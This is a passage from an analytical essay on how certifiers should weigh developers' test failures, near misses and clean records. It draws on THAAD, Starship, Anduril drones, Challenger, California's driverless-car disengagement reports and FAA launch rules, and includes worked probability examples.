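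The panel traced the failures to parts that engineers usually consider low-risk. According to *Rush to Failure* (Peters, 1998), it blamed poor design and fabrication, weak checks on the ground and pressure to move on. GAO put more of the blame on manufacturing than on design, and reported that independent reviewers thought the interceptor's design should be capable of doing the job. The difference matters for a successor because better manufacturing can remove manufacturing defects from new interceptors but would still reproduce a design mistake.

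The panel also complained that a single successful test could become the criterion for a major decision, such as buying operational missiles, as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Missile Defence Comment and Developments* (1998). Under the THAAD plan, the Army was to buy 40 interceptors for emergency use after the first hit, at an estimated cost of $225 million. But an interceptor that hit only a third of the time would have had about an 87% chance of at least one hit in five attempts. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Congress that one test was "a terrible measure of success or failure", and the Pentagon later abandoned the plan.

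Republican defence experts in Congress replied that the panel had not appreciated how urgently the country needed missile defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts Anti-Missile Defense Program*. Urgency can justify fielding a less reliable system, but it is a poor reason to skip ground tests if flight failures then cause longer delays than the tests would have. By May 1998 the programme was four years behind schedule, according to a senator whom the Congressional Research Service cites.

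### The third hit

Lyles said in July 1998 that THAAD needed three hits in five attempts to enter the next phase, engineering and manufacturing development. The Pentagon also lengthened the schedule, added ground tests and changed the contract so that Lockheed Martin could have to pay up to $75 million if the misses continued. The next attempt missed, which cost the company $15 million, but the following two hit.

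On 19 August 1999, Major General Peter Franklin announced that the Pentagon would not wait for a third hit by a THAAD prototype. A reporter pointed out that officials had raised the requirement from two hits to three only a year earlier. In the Department of Defense's *THAAD Missile Briefing* (1999), Franklin replied that the programme had no successes then, and that two in a row had since shown that the design worked. Another flight would cost about $15 million and keep the contractor's engineers busy with prototypes that the Army would never buy. He wanted them to work on the new interceptor, which would have 35 to 40 tests of its own.

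Requiring three hits in five attempts was already lenient, because an interceptor that hit half the time would have had a 50% chance of passing. Requiring only two hits in five raises that chance to 81%. The larger problem is that officials lowered the requirement after seeing good results. If they would have kept the three-hit requirement after bad results, it protected the public less than it seemed to.

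A third test could also have changed a reasonable person's mind. Suppose an assessor sets the earlier misses aside because quality control has improved, and thinks the interceptor's hit rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. Two hits raise the probability that the rate is 90% to 76%. A third hit would have raised it to 85%, but a miss would have cut it to 39%.

Franklin's best argument was that the prototypes were about to be replaced. The Pentagon's test director had said there was no reason to expect much better performance until the contractor built new hardware under better quality control. A third hit with an old interceptor would have been only indirect evidence about the new one, and the prototypes had already hit one target inside the atmosphere and another outside it. But GAO had warned in June that THAAD would also have to cope with countermeasures, which the target in that month's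 test did not use.

### The later record and the 1999 decision

THAAD went on to hit its target in all 16 attempts in a new series of tests that began in 2006, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021). The count leaves out four tests in which the target malfunctioned and nobody launched an interceptor, which is fair. Starting from a uniform prior, these results give 95% confidence that the chance of a hit is above about 84% in conditions like those of the tests.

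Lockheed Martin's *THAAD Media Kit* counts 17 hits in 17 attempts, but only 16 of them used a THAAD interceptor. The other hit is evidence about the radar and fire control, not about the interceptor that failed in the 1990s.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found that measures of THAAD's reliability still fluctuated greatly between tests in 2011 and 2012, and that the system might not be mature enough for its reliability to improve consistently. A system can hit every target in a planned test and still break down too often in the field. In March 2026, Globes' *Are there sufficient interceptors for the Iran war?* reported a congressional study that put THAAD's interception rate in combat at about 90%. That is broadly consistent with the tests, although wartime figures can rarely be checked as carefully.

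The later hits do not prove that Franklin was right, because they came from a redesigned interceptor and would probably have been just as numerous if the Pentagon had flown one more prototype first. Repeated misses by the new interceptor would not have proved him wrong either, because the redesign might have introduced new faults.

Persistence turned out differently in another American programme, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the United States against long-range missiles. It made 19 intercept attempts between 1999 and 2019, and the Missile Defense Agency lists eight of them as failures. In three of those, in 2000, 2002 and 2013, the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, though the cause may have differed each time. Officials carried on after early failures in both programmes, and someone judging only by results would praise them for one decision and blame them for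 the other, even if the evidence at the time had been equally good.

It is fairer to judge the decision by what officials knew in August 1999. Reviewers had judged the design sound, most of the known defects came from manufacturing, and the new interceptor would fly many times before production was due to begin. On that evidence, it was reasonable to stop testing the old prototypes. But Franklin announced only how many flights the new interceptor would probably make, when he should also have announced how many targets it had to hit.

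## Does counting failures against a developer discourage honest testing?

Counting failures can discourage honest testing if the certifier ignores how hard the tests were. Suppose a mower has a fault that a demanding test programme would reveal 80% of the time and a gentle one 10% of the time. Suppose also that the certifier approves 80% of applicants with clean records and 50% of those who report a failure, even one they have fixed. A developer who tests hard has a 56% chance of approval, compared with 77% for one who tests gently. The gentle tester is also far more likely to sell a mower that still has the fault.

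Developers can also protect their records by defining failure narrowly or by reporting late. But if failures carry no penalty, a careless developer can submit a poor first design and rely on testing to find the mistakes.

One way to avoid this problem is to give less credit for passing easy tests. If a clean record from gentle tests earned only a 50% chance of approval, the same as a reported failure, the gentle tester's overall chance would fall to 50%, while the demanding tester's would stay at 56%. Every failure would still count against the developer, but the certifier would have to know how hard each developer tested, and many records do not show this.

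### The case for failing early

SpaceX is the best-known advocate of "failing fast". Before the Starship prototype SN8 made its high-altitude flight in 2020, the company said it would measure success by "how much we can learn", not by completing specific objectives, according to collectSPACE. It had already built ten prototypes by then. The approach makes most sense when ground tests cannot reproduce flight conditions and nobody is on board, because losing a prototype is then a fairly cheap way to find a fault.

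Almost any explosion teaches engineers something, so a programme judged only by how much it learns can hardly fail. Avoiding a repeat of past failures is a stricter standard, and Deccan Herald reports that SpaceX counts doing so as major progress. Outsiders can check whether a failure has been repeated, at least if they know what caused it. SpaceX identified 11 corrective actions after losing a Starship in January 2025, according to FOX 4's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion*, but the next flight, in March, also failed. Scientific American's *SpaceX's Starship Succeeds in Final Test Flight of 2025* (2025) reports three explosive failures in a row that year, followed by two successes.

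If Starship had not improved at all, there would still have been a one in ten chance that its three failures all came before its two successes. The sequence is therefore only modest evidence of learning, and it is weaker still because the count starts at the first of those failures.

A failure may harm people other than the developer. After the January explosion, debris fell for about 50 minutes and endangered three passenger aircraft carrying 450 people, according to FAA documents described by Travel Tomorrow. SpaceX can choose to risk its own rockets, but it has no right to risk the lives of airline passengers. Leniency towards a failed test therefore depends on the precautions taken around it.

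Those precautions can fail too. On Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, the vehicle left its expected path and the autonomous flight safety system commanded it to destroy itself. The FAA wrote to SpaceX that the vehicle broke up only after "an unexpected delay". An experimental rocket may reasonably go off course, but the flight safety system is meant to prevent harm when it does. A certifier should judge that system's failures much more strictly than failures of the parts the flight was meant to test.

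Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, defends its failures in similar terms. Its president, Christian Brose, argued that America's pursuit of perfect technology has made development slow and failure unacceptable, according to Military Times' *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (2026). In November 2025, one of the company's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground in an Air Force test, and a second spiralled down soon after. A company spokesperson told Reuters that test failures were a "natural – and intentional" part of development (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*).

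Anduril also wrote that "we do fail … a lot". According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year. In one Altius trial, they found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and the drone flew successfully two days later. That is a good example of what testing is for, but the company chose it, so it may not be typical.

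An outsider would need the results of all the tests to work out how often the drone crashes. Anduril said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights went, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. The drone crashed about once in 1,000 hours if the two crashes were the only ones, but about once in 50 hours if there were 38 others.

Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet* accepts that prototypes fail, but objects that Anduril markets its systems as ready for battle and then excuses their failures as part of development. The objection is fair because what a failure shows depends partly on what the developer claimed at the time. It also matters that soldiers found some of the problems. Four people told Reuters that the first Ghost drones Anduril sent to Ukraine struggled against Russian electronic warfare. Anduril replied that everyone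 had trouble with jamming and that it had applied the lessons in a later model, the Ghost X. Even so, the earlier tests had not prepared the drone for the conditions in which customers used it.

### Sloppy designs and accepted anomalies

Some defence engineers think leniency has gone too far. *Reliability Growth Testing Effectiveness*, an Air Force laboratory study published online in 2006, reports that many reliability experts in the Department of Defense doubted the value of testing and fixing, which they said rewarded contractors for "sloppy initial designs". This is an opinion, but it gets some support from the National Research Council's finding that weapons that started out unreliable often stayed that way.

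In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how even careful engineers can come to accept departures from a design as normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. From the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of erosion seem more ordinary. In January 1986 a joint failed on a cold morning, and Challenger broke up, killing all seven crew.

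The engineers recorded the erosion and discussed it at formal reviews, so neither protecting people who report problems nor penalizing concealment would have been enough. But the standard they judged it by changed. A certifier can guard against this by comparing each anomaly with what the developer originally said should happen, instead of with the previous flight.

Experiments suggest that people readily treat a lucky escape as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

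In a second set of experiments, the researchers told only some participants about earlier near misses, and those participants were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. The exercise put no real mission at risk, but some participants were NASA staff, which makes it harder to attribute the result to inexperience.

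Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. They were more likely to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

Evidence from real operations is similar. Peter Madsen, who also co-wrote the study of learning from rocket failures, and Georgetown researchers studied safety data from 64 airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to The Enterprise, airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but learned from near misses only when there were obvious signs of risk.

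A test record that lists only failures omits near misses. Suppose a mower slides towards a pond four times in 100 outings and stops at the edge each time, although each slide had an even chance of ending in the water. The developer can truthfully report no failures. But the chance of escaping all four times was only 1 in 16, and we should expect the mower to end up in the pond about twice in the next 100 outings. A certifier who asks for near misses as well as failures will learn much more about this risk, and can do so before a failure occurs.

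### California's disengagement counts

From 2014, California required companies that tested driverless cars to report disengagements each year, and it published the reports for more than a decade. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement, which is similar to a near miss, as a case in which the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take over. The last full set of reports covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV.

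Journalists and companies used the counts to rank developers. In the reports for 2019, Baidu recorded one disengagement per 18,050 miles and Waymo one per 13,219. Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so its true average could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure is well within that range, so the counts don't establish that Baidu was ahead. The comparison also ignored where each company had driven.

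Companies objected to the rankings. Kyle Vogt of Cruise argued in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, that the figures were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for commercial service. Cruise had an interest in playing down the figures, but Zhao and colleagues, whose growth models used Waymo's disengagements, also warned against treating them as a measure of safety. Both had a point, because a company could improve its ranking by fixing its software, choosing easier streets or telling its drivers to wait longer before they took over, and readers could not tell from the published totals which it had done.

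The 2026 rules dropped disengagement reports, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. Industry had asked for this change to avoid reporting routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety.

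The old rule covered a takeover only when the technology failed or safety required it, although the department describes it as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Much of the trouble came from leaving each company to decide what safety required, and the new definition leaves companies a similar judgement. If a driver takes over because a learned controller mistook a pedestrian for a shadow while every sensor and computer worked normally, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though a certifier needs to know about exactly this kind of takeover.

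Companies must also report hard-braking events, which are easier to verify because the car's instruments record them. A developer could still game this measure by making the car brake more gently, even when it ought to stop at once.

Dropping the old counts was reasonable if their main use was to rank companies, but a takeover can still be useful evidence. The developer can replay it in a simulator without the driver's intervention to see whether the car would have hit anything. A regulator that collected those replays would learn which takeovers had prevented a crash, and would give companies less reason to discourage drivers from intervening.

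### Agreeing in advance what will count

Some rules are meant to protect useful tests by settling blame beforehand. Section 450.175 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020) allows a launch company to agree with the FAA that particular damage in a planned test will not count as a mishap. The company must describe the test's objectives, limits, expected outcomes, risks and uncertainties. It loses the exception if the test kills or seriously injures anyone, damages unrelated property or sends hazardous debris outside the planned area.

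The exception spares the company the investigation and delay that usually follow a mishap. *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap* reports that after SpaceX lost both stages on Starship's ninth flight in May 2025, the FAA decided that an approved exception covered the booster and required an investigation only of the upper stage. The Space Review observed that the pace of later flights would probably depend on how quickly SpaceX completed its mishap reviews.

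The requirement to state expected outcomes is the best part of the rule, because it makes a failure harder to call intentional afterwards. When a solid rocket motor exploded at an Anduril test site in 2026, the company called the event routine, while insiders described a slipping schedule (Popa, 2026, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*). A forecast written before the test would help an outsider judge how surprised the company had been.

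But an operator could list every kind of damage it can imagine, and the rule does not explicitly require it to say how likely each one is. The FAA's draft guidance counts excepted damage as neither a success nor a failure, which could change the record substantially. Suppose a booster attempts ten returns and four fail, three of them under exceptions. If the six successes still count, the record shows one failure in seven attempts, or 14%, although the booster failed 40% of the time. The FAA could avoid this by including the failure in its reliability estimate even when it excuses the operator from an investigation. It could also ask the operator for the probability of each expected outcome, then check over many tests whether the forecasts were accurate.

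If both sides fix the definition of failure before testing, as in the FAA's drone criteria, the developer can't narrow it after a bad result. But the developer may then stop tests just before they count as failures. For example, if a mower fails only when it leaves the lawn, an engineer can press the stop button whenever it gets close to the edge. The record should therefore include interrupted tests and the reason each was interrupted.

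### Protecting reports and punishing concealment

Aviation has long protected people who report their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA removes details that would identify the sender. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

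Protecting people from penalties when they report errors gives them a reason to report errors that nobody else would have noticed, but also ones that somebody has already noticed, simply to avoid the penalty. The greater limitation for a certifier is that anonymous reports can show that a hazard is common but not which applicant has it. A similar reporting system for autonomous vehicles would help the industry learn, but could not replace the applicant's own record.

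A certifier could instead protect the employee and still require the company to disclose the failure. Five days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller warned Uber's executives about its test cars, but they had an interest in continuing the tests. If he could have warned a regulator without risking his career, the regulator could have asked Uber for its damage reports.

Regulators can also penalise concealment. The FAA's launch rules require a company to keep the statements in its licence application accurate, and failing to act in accordance with those statements is sufficient grounds for revoking the licence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes such concealment a crime. These rules punish a developer for hiding a failure, as Cruise did when it left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but not for the failure itself.

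The penalty for concealing a failure has to be large if concealment is hard to detect. Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a developer $10 million in delays, and concealing it would carry a 10% chance of discovery. A developer who cared only about money would conceal the failure unless the penalty exceeded $100 million. Random inspections of test logs could deter concealment better than a larger fine, because if they raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough.

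Even a severe penalty for nondisclosure cannot make a company disclose failures it never recorded, and the penalty may encourage managers not to look for them. The certifier therefore must specify the minimum tests and the data the system must log, and treat missing logs as a breach in themselves. A company can also comply while hiding one serious failure among thousands of trivial ones, so it should have to rank its failures by the harm they could have caused and explain the worst in detail.

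### An applicant with no recorded failures

A clean record may mean that a developer built a good system or that it did little testing. Suppose a certifier initially thinks that an applicant is equally likely to have tested thoroughly or gently. For a new kind of mower, a thorough programme would record at least one failure 90% of the time, and a gentle one 20% of the time. If the applicant reports no failures, the probability that it tested thoroughly falls from 50% to 11%. The certifier then has good reason to ask for the test plan before giving credit for the clean record, though the record doesn't prove dishonesty.

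A lack of failures is weaker evidence of poor testing when a system is simple and uses well-understood parts, because even thorough tests may find nothing. It is also weaker evidence when it comes from a final test rather than a whole development history. A developer who found a dozen faults in earlier prototypes should expect the finished version to run cleanly, and if a reactor protection system handles thousands of realistic demands without failure, that record is good evidence of its reliability.

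A certifier can find out how much a clean record means by planting faults on purpose. It could put a different known fault into each of 20 copies of the mower's software and have the developer test them all without knowing what to look for. For a learned controller, it could have someone train a version without any examples of ponds. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the mower had a serious fault before the tests. A clean result reduces that chance to about 9% if the tests catch 90% of such faults, but only to 44% if they catch 20%. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the certifier should choose them from faults that escaped testing in comparable products, and keep the choice secret.

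The applicant may also have defined its record to exclude failures. It could have classified the failed prototypes as research, started the record when it renamed the product, or bought the design from a company whose prototypes had failed. The certifier should ask where the design and software came from and request the records of any earlier versions.

Once the certifier has this information, the applicant with more failures may have the stronger case. Suppose one developer reports twelve failures on slopes, in rain and around animals, and its mower has since run for 2,000 hours in those conditions without another failure. The certifier can be 95% confident that the mower now fails less than about once every 670 hours in those conditions. A rival's mower has never failed, but it has run for only 100 hours, all on a flat, dry lawn. At the same confidence level, the certifier can conclude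 only that it fails less than about once every 33 hours on such lawns.
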